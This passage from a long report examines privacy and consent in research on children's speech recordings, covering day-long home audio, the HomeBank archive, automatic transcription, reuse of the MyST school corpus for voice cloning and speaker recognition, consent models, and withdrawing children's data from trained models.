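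They argue that the risk to a family depends on how easily someone could identify it, how sensitive the recording is, and whether it could reach people who know the family or have power over it. If any of these is close to zero, so is the risk. Researchers have long shared videos of identifiable parents and children playing with toys, because the videos contain little that is sensitive. They cannot know how sensitive a home recording will be, so they have to rely on hiding the family's identity and controlling who listens. Most of the ten had come across something embarrassing or damaging in a recording, although they describe such moments as fairly rare.

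The child wearing the recorder is usually too young to give assent, so the parents decide, although a toddler who keeps pulling the recorder off has clearly shown that he doesn't want to wear it. Cychosz and colleagues suggest playing parents a sample clip and asking them to explain how to pause the device. On the consent form, researchers should warn parents that the recorder may pick up shouting or someone using the bathroom, and state whether people will listen to the whole day, short extracts or none of it.

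They also recommend waiting until after the recording, when parents have some idea of what is in it, to ask them whether researchers may listen. DARCLE, a network of researchers who work with day-long recordings, cautions that parents may find it hard to refuse a researcher who already has the recording. Letting them answer online a few days later would ease the pressure. DARCLE also advises using one form for taking part and another for donating the recording to an archive, with about three choices on the second form, including not donating.

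### Pausing and deleting

Parents can normally pause the recorder or take it off the child at any time. This lets them keep a planned call to the doctor private, but a couple in the middle of a row will probably forget about the recorder. Families who do pause it may forget to start it again. Cychosz and colleagues therefore suggest a logbook in which parents note the times of any parts of the recording that the researchers should delete or not listen to.

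Parents could also review the recording themselves, but few have time to listen to 16 hours of audio. Even deleting a passage they remember can be difficult. Researchers using LENA could cut ten minutes from the exported audio, but Cychosz and colleagues knew of no way to cut them from the original file, so a team would have to delete that whole file. Researchers should check whether their equipment allows partial deletion before they promise it.

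*Evaluating Users’ Experiences of a Child Multimodal Wearable Device* (McElwain, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes LittleBeats, a recorder the researchers built that also measures heart activity and movement. They reminded parents several times that they could switch it off or have all or part of a recording destroyed. Software processed the audio, and staff listened only to snippets to check the software's accuracy. Staff had to stop listening at once if they heard a family discussing its health or money.

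Deciding how long to keep the audio is harder. *IRB*, a chapter in an online guide to day-long recordings, strongly discourages researchers from promising to destroy it after the analysis. It argues that some risks, such as the discomfort of being recorded, have already passed by then, while the recording can still be useful. But as long as the file exists, it could leak, or new software could extract more from it than the family expected. Cychosz and colleagues also advise including as little detail as possible about storage and sharing in the consent form, since plans change and a researcher might later break a specific promise. That is convenient for researchers but fits poorly with data minimisation. A fixed retention period, with a review before any extension, would give parents something definite to agree to.

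### Siblings, visitors and recording laws

A home recording includes people who never met the researchers. Parents can give permission for a nine-year-old sister, but she is old enough to be asked too. For visitors, Cychosz and colleagues suggest a card that explains the study and how to have a conversation deleted. In public, the family could put a warning sign on the device or wear distinctive clothing, though other children might tease a child who looked different.

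The legal minimum for consent to recording varies by place. In 2020, Cychosz and colleagues counted 12 US states, including California and Illinois, where everyone in a recorded conversation had to consent. Most other states and Canada required only one person's consent, while Germany required everyone's. A family that drives to another state for the weekend may therefore be subject to two sets of rules. There are exceptions for places where people cannot reasonably expect privacy.

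Even where the law requires only one party's consent to a recording, some cases are doubtful. For example, the toddler's grandmother might chat with a neighbour in the kitchen while his parents are out. Neither woman has agreed to be recorded, and the researchers would need legal advice on whether the parents' consent on behalf of a two-year-old in the same room is enough.

Some teams do more than the law requires. *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data*, the plan for a study that records people's daily lives in Utah, notes that state law requires only the participant's consent. Participants still wear a badge so others know they are recording. McElwain and colleagues required every adult in the home to consent through an online form. Parents had to switch the recorder off while anyone who had not consented was there. This arrangement is the fairest to visitors, but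 the recordings leave out some of the people a child hears.

Removing bystanders' voices from a recording is slow, and often impossible when people talk at the same time. Cychosz and colleagues advise researchers not to share or publish recordings of third parties without their consent. This advice is hard to follow if a team shares whole days of audio that nobody has listened to.

### Signs of abuse

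A researcher who listens to recordings of families at home may hear a child being hurt or threatened. Many countries require certain professionals, such as teachers and doctors, to report suspected abuse, and some US states extend the duty to everyone. These laws don't always name researchers, but many researchers also teach at a university or treat patients, and may have to report for that reason. According to DARCLE, some earlier LENA researchers said they would not report abuse or other illegal activities, a promise that may itself be illegal.

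Parents have to know about this exception to confidentiality before they agree. Some will then decline, and others may hide what they do, but Cychosz and colleagues accept this as the price of being honest. They want each team to settle the following with its ethics board before recording starts:

- whether its members have a legal duty to report, and to whom
- what counts as a reportable event
- whether staff will search for signs of abuse or act only on what they happen to hear
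- whether the team will tell the family about a report

The delay between recording and listening makes these decisions harder. An assistant may hear a threat three years after someone made it, when the child could be safe or in worse danger. Assistants are often students from a different background than the family and may misjudge what they hear. A mistaken report can do serious harm, especially in communities that authorities have treated badly. Cychosz and colleagues mention the "Sixties Scoop" in Canada, when authorities took many Indigenous children from their families. They advise training assistants in the customs of the families they listen to and leaving the final decision to a supervisor.

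Courts can also demand recordings for reasons unrelated to abuse, for example in a custody dispute. In US legal proceedings, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the NIH lets researchers refuse to identify study participants. It does not apply where a law requires disclosure, so a team cannot use it to avoid reporting abuse.

### HomeBank and TalkBank

Day-long recordings are expensive to make, and a team usually studies only a small part of what they contain. HomeBank, an archive of thousands of them, lets other researchers use the rest. It has belonged since 2015 to TalkBank, the group of language archives that also includes CHILDES. TalkBank's *Data Access Levels* sets out four levels:

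| Level | What users have to do | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Web pages and analysis software |
| Registration | Give an e-mail address and choose a password | Much of TalkBank, including CHILDES |
| Approved | Show that they hold a research post and agree to the rules | Most of HomeBank and several clinical collections |
| Controlled | Also attend an interview and prove that they have had ethics training | Some HomeBank collections and recordings of people with psychosis |

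HomeBank's procedure is stricter than the third row suggests. HomeBank's *Membership* requires every member to have a phone call about confidentiality and submit a certificate of training in human subjects research. Members should ideally be the most senior researchers who will use the data, and they are responsible for their students. For the most sensitive collections, members also need permission from the researcher who contributed the recordings.

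Members then sign HomeBank's *Data Use Agreement for Unvetted (Password-protected) Recordings*. They may share the files only with people they directly supervise, and they must keep track of copies, report breaches and delete files on request, for instance when a participant withdraws. Unlike the lab in Reykjavik, HomeBank has a list of members it can contact, but it still depends on them to delete the files.

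A small part of HomeBank is open to anyone, and those recordings are carefully checked before release. Under the *Vetting Manual* (VanDam, Warlaumont and colleagues, 2018), a trained person listens to the entire recording, using one label for passages that must be removed and another for passages the team should discuss. Full names, addresses, dates of birth, medical details, gossip and furious arguments are normally removed. First names, city names, minor quarrels and most swearing stay in, unless they would identify or shame someone in that context.

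Researchers disagree about which remarks are too personal to keep. The manual keeps remarks like "I go poopy in the potty", whereas Cychosz and colleagues give potty training as an example of something a child might later find embarrassing. Bergelson Lab's *personal information guidelines* tell staff to mark a passage when in doubt. The stricter approach seems right for files that anyone can download, since the child had no say and nobody can take back the copies.

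The bigger problem is the time that checking takes. One collection from California's San Joaquin Valley contains 166 day-long recordings, and VanDam and colleagues report that only 11 have passed the full double check for public release. If the other 155 last 16 hours each, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to hear them once. Meanwhile, HomeBank's members can use the whole collection, so most families are protected only by the rules on who may listen. HomeBank is developing a tool that would let researchers run an analysis without receiving the audio, which would protect families better than a signed promise.

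TalkBank's *IRB Approval* argues that audio is no less confidential than a transcript once the identifying details are removed, because software can match a voice only against a pool of voices it already has. Software does need such a pool, but these pools exist and are growing. Cychosz and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone would identify a typical participant by voice, but warn that somebody could one day match research recordings with named voices from smart speakers. A neighbour could also recognise a participant's voice without software.

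### Sending recordings to AI companies

TalkBank's *Ground Rules* forbid anyone to put its data into commercial products, including large language models. Registered companies may use the data to develop algorithms, but "the data themselves cannot be included in models". A company that trains a speech recogniser on the recordings could argue that it follows this rule because the finished model contains only numbers.

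Researchers may upload data for analysis to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the transcription company Rev-AI and similar services only if they have opted out of data storage. TalkBank lists the settings to change, such as "improve the model for everyone" at OpenAI and "Help improve Claude" at Anthropic. Judging by their names, these two settings control training. A company can stop training on a file and still keep a copy for a while, so researchers should look for an explicit commitment to delete it. TalkBank's staff often use Rev-AI, which they set to delete the data automatically after processing.

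The agreement that HomeBank members sign bars them from sharing unvetted recordings with "any entity" apart from people they supervise, which clearly excludes AI companies. TalkBank also requires researchers to keep identifiable downloads on a local device to comply with its Certificate of Confidentiality. Read literally, these terms rule out commercial services regardless of their settings, and HomeBank could prevent mistakes by saying so explicitly. The HBCD Study, a large American study of child development, explicitly prohibits researchers from entering its data into ChatGPT or other generative AI tools.

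A team can avoid uploading anything by running the software on its own computers. This is possible with Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI that anyone can download.

### Transcribing a whole day automatically

Until recently, Whisper and similar programs produced unusable transcripts of home recordings, because the microphone is on a moving child, the adults may be in the next room and the television is often on. Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025), in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, got better results by finding the parts that software could transcribe reliably and leaving most of the speech untranscribed.

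They used four collections of English recordings, two from the United States and one each from England and Canada. They took ten recordings from each collection, and from each recording fifteen randomly chosen two-minute stretches that people had already transcribed. These stretches contained 193 minutes of usable adult speech. They transcribed every utterance with Whisper and trained a second program to predict which transcripts had a word error rate of no more than 30%, using information such as Whisper's confidence and whether a smaller version of Whisper had produced the same words. They trained this program on three collections and tested it on the fourth, repeating the process so that each collection was used once for testing.

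| Method | Share of adult speech kept | Average word error rate | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone, keeping everything | 100% | 51% | 52% |
| With selection | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| With very strict selection | 8% | 6% | 0% |
| With selection, and software also finding the utterances | 22–32% | 18–33% | 3–17% |

A median of 0% means at least half of the selected utterances matched the human transcript word for word. The last row gives the range across the four collections. It is the most realistic row, because in a new recording nobody has marked where each utterance begins. Some of the remaining errors hardly matter. When Kocharov and colleagues examined 200 selected utterances in which the two transcripts differed, only a quarter were real mistranscriptions. In many of the others, Whisper had written "going to" for "gonna" or tidied up a broken sentence.

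The test covered only adults speaking English. Children's speech is much harder for software to recognise, and the software may be weaker in other languages. But transcribing even a quarter of what adults say over thousands of days would let researchers study which words children hear, whereas before they could mostly only count them.

### When a recording becomes searchable

Families used to have some protection because nobody had time to listen to the recordings. The guide's chapter on ethics applications offers researchers ready-made text based on this, which explains that no human will study the recordings in full because they are so long, and that software will only sort and count the sounds, so "the content of what is said is not inspected". A team that transcribes the same files with Whisper can no longer say this. It can search the transcripts of a thousand days of family life for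 "Street", "doctor" or "divorce" in seconds, and so can anyone who steals them.

The error rates protect families less than they might seem to. Suppose a family mentions its street five times in a day, and software gets the name right three times in ten. If each mention is an independent chance, someone searching for the address has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding it at least once. Someone using the same software to remove the address has to catch all five mentions, and has about a one in 400 chance (0.3⁵) of doing so. Real mentions are not independent, and a street name may be harder to recognise than this, since Kocharov and colleagues warn that software may replace a rare word with a common one. But finding one mention is still easier than catching all of them. This supports the 2018 advice against leaving the vetting to software, although software could help by showing the human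 listener where to start.

The risk also grows while the audio is archived, because a team can later run a better recogniser over it, even if the family agreed only to word counts. Transcribing such a recording would be a secondary use that the parents had no reason to expect. Researchers should ask the families again if they can reach them, and otherwise ask the ethics board. DARCLE advises teams to keep families' contact details for as long as possible for such cases. If the board approves, the team should remove names from the transcripts before sharing them outside the team, and protect the transcripts as carefully as the audio.

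Searchable transcripts also make it harder to decide what to do about abuse. Unlike a team that only counts words, a team with transcripts could search every recording for threats against a child, and it would have to explain why it did or did not. A recogniser that makes this many mistakes would miss real threats and flag harmless jokes, so someone would have to listen to each flagged passage before the team reported anything.

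### What families worry about

Parents are warier of audio recording than of other measurements. McElwain and colleagues cite a survey in which Levin and others asked 210 American parents with a child aged five or under about hypothetical studies. Of these parents, 71.4% were at least somewhat willing to take part if the device measured movement or bodily signals, but only 47.1% were if it recorded audio at home. Cychosz and colleagues add that only 15% were "extremely willing" to collect audio.

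Parents who have taken part are less worried. McElwain and colleagues interviewed 42 parents after two days of recording with LittleBeats and found mixed views on privacy. Those with few concerns said that they could stop the recording at any time, that it captured only ordinary family life, or that software rather than people would analyse it. In a second study, 110 parents answered a questionnaire after three days of recording, and on average they leaned towards not being worried about the audio. These results are consistent with the survey, because parents who dislike being recorded would mostly have chosen not to take part. The families in the interviews were also largely white and well educated. Analysis by software is also less reassuring if the software can transcribe what families say.

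Technical safeguards seem to persuade only some parents. In *A survey on the attitudes of parents with young children*, about half the parents gave the same answer whether or not software would anonymise the data during collection. Levin's survey also found that mentioning such techniques made little difference. Cychosz and colleagues suspect that the parents did not understand them, but some may simply not want a microphone in the house.

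In a study in rural Nepal, acceptance also depended on the rest of the household. Maharjan, Poudyal and colleagues (2021), in *Passive sensing on mobile devices to improve mental health services*, gave 38 mothers aged 15 to 25 a phone that recorded 30 seconds of sound every 15 minutes for two weeks and tracked their location and movement. The researchers had explained the study to a representative of each household beforehand, but privacy concerns and a lack of family involvement still made it less acceptable. They concluded that they should involve families more and explain the benefits better. In *Procedures to Select Digital Sensing Technologies for Passive Data Collection With Children*, a study in South Africa and Nepal, caregivers feared that continuous recording would start arguments at home and make people express their feelings less.

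Many families who join a study share a lot of audio. *Variation in Everyday Maternal Sensitivity Predicts Infants’ Real‐Time Physiological Regulation* draws on a study in Austin, Texas, in which 77 of 87 families shared continuous audio from a recorder worn by their baby, with a median of about 70 hours per family.

### What a laboratory cannot show

Researchers accept these difficulties because laboratory sessions are a poor guide to how families talk. A mother who plays with her son for 20 minutes in front of a researcher will probably talk to him more than she does while cooking. The session also leaves out his siblings, the television and the long stretches when nobody speaks to him. Kocharov and colleagues consider day-long recordings much more representative than laboratory sessions or home videos.

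Some American studies have found that children learn language faster when they hear more speech addressed to them, and programmes that encourage parents to talk more rely on such findings. Cychosz and colleagues point out that this link may not exist in societies with other ideas about raising children, and that researchers should check before making recommendations for the whole world. Day-long recordings can include families in remote villages, who could hardly visit a university laboratory. Researchers have also used the method with children who have autism or hearing loss, and speakers of endangered languages could use it to document everyday conversation.

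Day-long recordings also have limits. Any single day may be unusual, audio doesn't capture gestures, and people who know about the recorder may behave differently. But a family is less likely to keep up that change in behavior for 16 hours than for 20 minutes.

Researchers often need less audio than they collect. A recorder that switches on for 50 seconds every 12 minutes can show how often a child hears speech, though not how a conversation develops. One team posted half-second clips from many children online and asked volunteers to classify whether each sound came from a baby, an older child or an adult. The clips were too short to reveal what anyone was talking about. Researchers who only want to know how many words a child hears can delete the audio after checking the software's counts against a sample. They have to keep it longer if they want to know which words the child hears, and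 should then tell the parents that software will transcribe what they say.

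## My Science Tutor: school recordings reused to train models

Between 2008 and 2017, 1,371 American pupils in grades three to five (aged roughly eight to eleven) talked about magnets, soil and the moon with Marni, an animated science tutor on a laptop. Their answers became the My Science Tutor corpus (MyST), which contains about 393 hours of speech. Engineers have since used it to build speech recognisers, artificial children's voices and software that tells one pupil from another. The parents had signed forms that allowed wide sharing, but at the time software could not yet copy a voice from a few seconds of audio.

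### What the families signed

After a science lesson, each pupil spent 15 to 20 minutes alone with the tutor, wearing a headset and holding down the spacebar to answer its questions. Pradhan, Cole and Ward (2024), in *My Science Tutor (MyST)*, report that the University of Colorado's ethics board approved a permission form for parents and an assent form for pupils. The team then checked by hand that it had both forms for every child in the corpus. An earlier version of the paper, *MY SCIENCE TUTOR (MyST)* (2023), adds that the forms explicitly allowed the team to distribute "anonymous" recordings and transcripts for research and commercial use.

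Calling the data "anonymous" overstated the protection, because they are pseudonymised at best. The team stored no names and did not record each pupil's age, gender or first language, so it published fewer personal details than the Icelandic lab did. But the voices are unaltered, and each file name contains a code for the school, a number for the pupil and the date of the session. The paper also names the school district, Boulder Valley in Colorado. A former teacher who remembers which week her class studied magnetism might work out the school's code and then recognise a voice. Researchers need the pupil numbers to know which recordings belong together, but the team could have replaced the dates with session numbers.

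Before release, the team removed damaged files, long silences, and answers with a lot of noise or other people talking. The papers don't describe any search for names that children said aloud, though Hansen and colleagues recommend cutting such names. Only about 45% of the answers have transcripts, so a name in the rest could easily have gone unnoticed. Questions about electric circuits prompt few personal remarks, but a nine-year-old may still mention that her brother Josh has a torch.

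Researchers can use the corpus free for non-commercial work after accepting a data use agreement. Companies need a commercial licence from Boulder Learning, which developed the corpus. By 2023, ten organisations had bought one, and about 40 universities and other non-profit groups had downloaded the recordings. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *User License Agreement for MyST Children's Conversational Speech* protects Boulder Learning's property better than it protects the pupils. It restricts users to non-commercial education, research and technology development, and forbids them to republish more than short excerpts. But like the consortium's terms for the Icelandic recordings, it does not forbid users to identify a child or require them to delete her files if she withdraws. It also does not mention voice cloning.

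### What other teams have done with the recordings

Parents who let their children talk to a computer could have foreseen some of the later uses of the recordings, such as helping computers understand children. *ChildVox*, which tests and trains models on 17 collections of sounds that children make, uses MyST for this purpose. *RealClass* (2025) simulated noisy classrooms by playing transcribed MyST answers over a background of untranscribed ones. This gave a new use to the recordings that people had checked least, although the use itself sounds harmless.

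Parents had less reason to expect *FT-Boosted SV* (2025), which used the voices of 1,354 MyST pupils in work on recognising individual speakers in classrooms. Such software can help a researcher count how often each pupil speaks, but it could also pick out one child in a recording that has no names. *Child-Centric Voice Anonymization* (Tushar, Miao and Tong, 2026) instead used MyST to tune a system to disguise children's voices without making them sound like adults. The disguises were AI-generated voices, so no pupil was given another real child's voice.

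Voice cloning is the hardest use to reconcile with what parents knew when they signed. *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results for Child Speech* (2022) described an attempt to tune a speech synthesiser on one MyST pupil's recordings. The output was robotic and barely intelligible, and no pupil had recorded enough speech to do better. *Improved Child Text-to-Speech Synthesis through Fastpitch-based Transfer Learning* (2023) used 55 hours from the corpus to produce intelligible synthetic speech. By November 2026, a single clip of about four seconds was enough to clone a child's voice. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 80 MyST pupils and generated about 200 sentences in each, for a total of almost 26 hours of synthetic speech.

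Goodarzi and colleagues tested whether artificial speech could stand in for scarce recordings, which might one day spare other children from being recorded. Artificial speech helped when the recogniser had no real children's speech to learn from, but adding it to real recordings did not improve recognition of children from the same collection. The researchers also cloned the voices of children from a second collection, in which pupils told stories from pictures. Five cloned voices worked about as well as 80 for recognising other children in that collection, though using 40 helped with children from elsewhere. A team that wanted to minimise data would therefore start with five.

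The forms probably covered this work, since they allowed research use in general. But a parent who agrees to let strangers hear her son's recordings has not obviously agreed to let them make his voice say things he never said.

Teams also differ on whether they may send the recordings to AI companies. *ChildVox* compared its models with Google's Gemini on only five collections and left out MyST so that no restricted data would reach an outside company. Tushar and colleagues mixed MyST recordings with other voices and used an OpenAI model to transcribe the mixed audio. The consortium's agreement forbids users to "retransmit" the data, but it should also cover transcription services, which it doesn't mention.

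Papers that reuse recordings often give little detail about the original permission. Kocharov and colleagues, who transcribed day-long home recordings, marked ethics approval and consent "not applicable" because they had collected nothing new. They said they had kept to the original consents, but a reader cannot tell what those allowed. *ChildVox* lists the licence of each of its 17 collections, but four are given as "Not Specified". *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), which reuses videos of young children, sets a better example. It lists how each source obtained consent and who oversaw the collection, and it withholds from public release the videos that came from a parent-coaching programme. But its entry for a set of public YouTube videos refers only to the dataset's own terms, which leaves unclear whether anyone asked the children or their parents.

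### Four ways to ask permission

The wording of the form decides which of these uses a team can later defend. Researchers can choose among four models of consent, shown here with sample wording for the parent of an eight-year-old:

| Model | Sample wording | If someone proposes a new use |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "We will use your child's recordings only to improve the science tutor at her school. We will delete them by June 30, 2029." | The team has to ask the family again or do without the recordings |
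| Broad | "We may share the recordings, without her name, with universities and companies that study or build speech technology. We don't yet know everything they will do, and we will not ask you again." | The archive decides |
| Tiered | "Please answer yes or no to each. Others may use my child's recordings to build software that (a) works out what children say, (b) recognises who is speaking, (c) speaks in an artificial voice based on hers. Companies may use them for (d) commercial products." | The archive supplies only recordings whose families said yes to that kind of use |
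| Renewed | "We will ask you again every three years, and we will ask your child herself when she turns 18." | The family can reconsider at the next date |

Specific permission is the easiest to understand, but it would have prevented MyST from becoming a public corpus. The broad permission that made the corpus possible left parents to guess what they were agreeing to.

Tiered permission suits children's speech better because the uses carry different risks. A mother might gladly let her daughter's recordings help computers understand children but not want a computer to talk like her daughter. The archive has to store the answers with each child's files and give different users different versions of the collection, which makes results harder to compare. Parents stop reading long lists, so four questions are probably enough. The child can answer simpler versions of the same questions, such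 as "Can people use your voice to teach computers to understand kids?" and "Is it OK if a computer learns to sound like you?"

Renewing permission takes more work, because families move and the team has to keep names and addresses for years. It works well with the tiered form, since a parent can then change one answer without withdrawing altogether.

Australia's My Voice Library offers children a limited choice of this kind. It collects audio and video from children aged 8 to 18 who have cerebral palsy and dysarthria, which makes speech slow, weak and hard to understand. Ordinary speech recognisers fail even when dysarthria is mild. According to the project's protocol, *My Voice Library* (2026), the children repeat words and sentences in games, and engineers will use the recordings to develop software that recognises their speech as they talk. Caregivers sign consent forms, and the children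 assent. By April 2026 the project had recruited 13 of a planned 99 children.

Participants can choose whether to allow personalised research in addition to general research. Personalised research could produce a recogniser adapted to one child's speech, while general research uses the recordings to study dysarthria or build tools for others. The distinction is useful because a child may care much more about personalised research. But the protocol offers it only as an addition, so a family that wanted only a recogniser for its own child would apparently have to accept general use too.

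The protocol openly states that audio and video "cannot be 100% deidentified". Software alters the children's faces where possible, and outside researchers must have ethics approval and apply for access, which lasts 12 months and can be extended for another 12. The project itself will keep the recordings forever. If a family withdraws, staff delete the files from active storage within two or three working days, but not from the daily backups, and they will not ask researchers who already have copies to delete them. This last limit seems unnecessary, because the project knows who those researchers are and when their access ends, and could write to them the same day.

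### When the child turns 18

Pradhan, Cole and Ward (2021) released *MyST Children's Conversational Speech* through the Linguistic Data Consortium in June 2021, when the first MyST pupils were in their twenties. Almost all the others have since turned 18. The consortium's agreement gives these former pupils no way to reconsider what their parents signed, whereas an Icelandic speaker can invoke the GDPR's right to erasure.

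There are decent arguments for letting broad permission stand. Parents make many decisions that outlast childhood, and these parents decided lawfully, with their children's assent. Researchers need a stable corpus to compare results from one year to the next. To ask everyone again, the team would have to keep a list of names for a decade, when destroying that list is one of the best ways to protect the children. A woman of 25 also no longer sounds as she did at eight, so the recording may expose her less than a recent one would.

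Parents decide for a child because she cannot yet decide for herself, and that reason disappears when she turns 18. Her own assent at eight doesn't replace adult consent, since she could hardly have foreseen what a company might do with a voice model. Unlike with most parental decisions, the archive relies on the parents' permission again each time it sends out another copy of the recording. Even if her voice has changed, the recording may still contain a story she told about her family.

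The parents' permission should therefore continue to justify what researchers did before she turned 18, including the papers they published and the models they trained. But it should not justify new sharing indefinitely if someone could reasonably ask her. My Voice Library could easily ask, because it invites families to leave contact details for future studies. Its protocol does not mention asking participants again when they become adults.

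Many former pupils will not reply. Suppose an archive writes to 1,000 of them, and 300 say yes, 50 say no and 650 do not answer. The archive would lose about two-thirds of the corpus if it treated silence as refusal, but counting silence as agreement would repeat the mistake of the opt-out letter. A reasonable compromise is to keep supplying the recordings of those who don't answer for low-risk work, such as speech recognition under a signed agreement, but to stop supplying them for voice cloning, speaker recognition or new commercial licences.

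For MyST, the school district could announce a way to withdraw. A former pupil would not know her number in the corpus, but she might remember her school and the year she studied magnetism. The dates in the file names would then help her find her recordings, though they also make it easier for others to identify her.

### Withdrawing from a trained model

Removing a pupil from the corpus is technically simple because all her files carry the same number. Curriculum Associates, an education company, similarly gives each audio file in its children's speech service an identifier so that it can delete the file on request. Removing the influence of her recordings from a model already trained on them is harder.

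A speech recogniser contains millions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns sound into text. During training, the software predicts what a child said, compares the prediction with the transcript and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this thousands of times with batches of recordings from many children. One pupil's answers may change a great many weights, but later batches change the same weights again, so no part of the finished model can be traced to that pupil alone, and deleting the pupil's audio does not alter the weights.

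Teams can deal with this in several ways, none of them free.

The form can set a cut-off date by saying, "You can withdraw your child until March 1. After that we will start training, and we will not be able to take her recordings out of the model." This is honest and takes the team almost no effort, but it puts the burden on families, who may not learn of a use that worries them until years later. It also works badly for a shared corpus, because every new user starts training on a different day. The archive can still promise that no one who downloads the corpus after a withdrawal will receive the child's files.

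*Retraining.* The team deletes her recordings and trains the model again from the point before it first used them. This takes little computing for a small model. Goodarzi and colleagues adapted Whisper-small, which has 244 million weights, on four graphics processors in at most 4,000 training steps. To remove a child, they could repeat that stage from the original Whisper. A company that had used her voice to train a large model from scratch would have to repeat far more training. Either way, the loss of accuracy would be negligible, because the average MyST pupil contributed about 167 of nearly 229,000 answers, or 0.07%. The team could reduce the work by collecting withdrawals and retraining once a year. It would also have to repeat its tests and persuade users to replace the old model.

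*Keeping the weights private.* If a model runs only on the team's own server, the team can replace it for everyone at once. If the team publishes the weights, as Tushar and colleagues did, anyone can keep the old version. But private weights make the results harder for others to check, and a hospital or school has to send children's audio to the team's server instead of running the model on its own computer. Publishing can therefore expose the children in the training data while protecting those whose speech is processed later, so the better choice depends on which group faces the greater risk.

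Engineers are also developing "unlearning" methods, which try to remove the effect of particular recordings without fully retraining the model. It is hard to prove that these methods remove the effect completely, so a consent form should not rely on them.

How much withdrawal matters depends partly on whether an attacker could extract the recordings from a trained model, a risk that the EU's data protection board takes seriously. Goodarzi and colleagues cloned MyST voices directly from the recordings, so their work does not demonstrate this risk. It does show that controlling the audio matters most, since anyone with a four-second clip can clone a voice without attacking a model.

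A trained model may still reveal information about the children whose recordings it was trained on. Someone who has a clip of a child could test whether a recogniser transcribes it unusually well compared with similar clips that weren't in the training data. If so, the child was probably in the training data. For MyST this would reveal little more than that the child went to school in Boulder Valley, but for a corpus of children with a speech disorder it could reveal a diagnosis. Models that produce audio need more care than models that produce text, because they could reproduce a child's voice. Tushar and colleagues published a system that includes a speech generator tuned on MyST. They measured how well it hides the speaker in a new recording, but this doesn't show whether it has retained the voices it was trained on. A team should test for both before publishing the weights.

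### Licences that restrict what a model is used for

A team that publishes a model can restrict how it is used. The *ChildVox* team plans to release its code and most of its models under a Responsible AI License, which allows free use except for listed purposes. The team prohibits clinical or diagnostic use, surveillance, applications that invade privacy, and commercial use. The ban on commercial use is stricter than the terms MyST parents signed.

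Some of these limits are hard to apply. *ChildVox* illustrates what its models can do by comparing how often children speak at different language levels, and its developers hope to support early screening. A speech therapist who used the same model to decide which pupils needed an assessment would probably be making clinical use of it. If the developers want to allow research on screening but not screening itself, the licence needs to define the difference.

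Those who issued such a licence have the most direct power to enforce it. They can demand that a user stop, and sue for breach of the terms if the user refuses. But they would first have to find out about the breach, and a company that built a *ChildVox* model into a classroom monitoring product would have little reason to mention it. A university may not want to pay for a lawsuit in another country over a model it gives away. Such licences also often rely on copyright, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

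The children have even less power, because they are not parties to the licence. A former pupil who discovered that her recordings had helped train a surveillance tool would have to persuade the developers to act or find a privacy law that the tool broke. Boulder Learning could enforce its own terms against someone who misused the corpus, but those terms do not mention surveillance. *ChildVox* does pass on some conditions from its sources, since models derived from one TalkBank collection remain subject to TalkBank's rules. MyST's licence could likewise require anyone who trains a model on the corpus to forbid identification and voice cloning in that model's licence.

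These licences are still worth having. A school district's lawyers will read the terms before they buy a product, and a clear ban gives a cautious engineer a reason to refuse. But a licence restrains only people who intend to follow it, and it is a poor substitute for withholding a model that could do serious harm.

### Classrooms where some families refuse

In August 2026 the parent of an American kindergartner posted a video about a form in the school's welcome packet requesting permission to record the boy saying words and sentences. The school would save the recordings and compare them with later ones as he moved through school. The parent refused and asked why the school needed to keep the recordings when it could track progress in other ways. The Daily Dot's *Parent Questions AI Voice Recording in Kindergarten Classroom* (2026) reports that an account on X then suggested the forms were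 part of a long-term programme to train AI. The outlet could not verify the school's policies, and nothing in the video shows that anyone planned to train a model. One commenter, whose son was in speech therapy, wished someone had offered them such recordings.

A form that stated the retention period and ruled out using the recordings to train models would have resolved much of this. The parent also claimed to be the only one in the class who had refused. If that is right, the teacher has to record all the other children without recording that parent's child, even though they all talk in the same room.

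MyST largely avoided recording children without permission because each pupil worked alone with a headset, and the microphone recorded only while the pupil held down the spacebar. A child whose parents refused would not put on a headset. Other voices still got into some recordings, and the team could remove them only from answers that someone had transcribed or checked. A classmate without permission could still be audible in the rest.

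Ordinary lessons and group work are harder, and researchers usually combine several measures.

The teacher can seat children who don't have permission to be recorded at the far end of the room, away from the microphone. The microphone may still pick them up, because sound bounces off hard walls, loud voices carry, and children move about. Seating them separately also shows the whole class whose parents said no, and may put a pupil far from her friends or the board.

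**Separate microphones.** Hansen and colleagues recommend omnidirectional microphones for recording several speakers. These are the worst choice when some families have refused, because they pick up sound from all sides. It is better to give each child who has permission a headset or a small wearable recorder, which will record the wearer much more loudly than anyone else. But the device will still pick up the child at the next desk, and it again shows who is taking part. The other children could wear switched-off devices, as long as someone tells them the devices are off.

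Holmes notes that researchers may have to remove the voices of people who did not consent. Someone first has to listen to those voices to find them, which is already more than the family agreed to. When two children talk at once, removing one child's voice also removes the other's. The remaining replies can reveal what was removed, as when a classmate answers, "I'm sorry your dad moved out, Ella."

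Software does not yet solve this. Tushar and colleagues artificially mixed pairs of voices and tried to extract one speaker's voice so that they could disguise it. Pairs of children were the hardest to separate, and their transcripts were worse than those of other pairs even when the two voices barely overlapped. A real classroom has more than two voices. The extraction model was trained only on adult voices, so one trained on children's voices may do better.

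The method also needs a short sample of any voice it extracts. To remove Ella's voice automatically, the researchers would need a recording of her, which her parents refused. They could instead extract the voice of each child who has permission and discard everything else. Ella's voice would then remain only where the software made a mistake, but a person would still have to check for those mistakes.

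It is safest to record a small group in another room, including only children who want to take part and whose parents have given permission. The rest of the class can do the same activity unrecorded. The recordings will then lack the natural noise of a full classroom, which researchers may have wanted to study. If they need the whole class, they should find out how many families refuse before they buy microphones, and be ready to choose another class. Hansen and colleagues advise working with teachers and school districts to recruit families. A teacher can also warn the team when a seating plan or a row of headsets would embarrass a particular child.

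## Recognising and disguising a child's voice: the experiments

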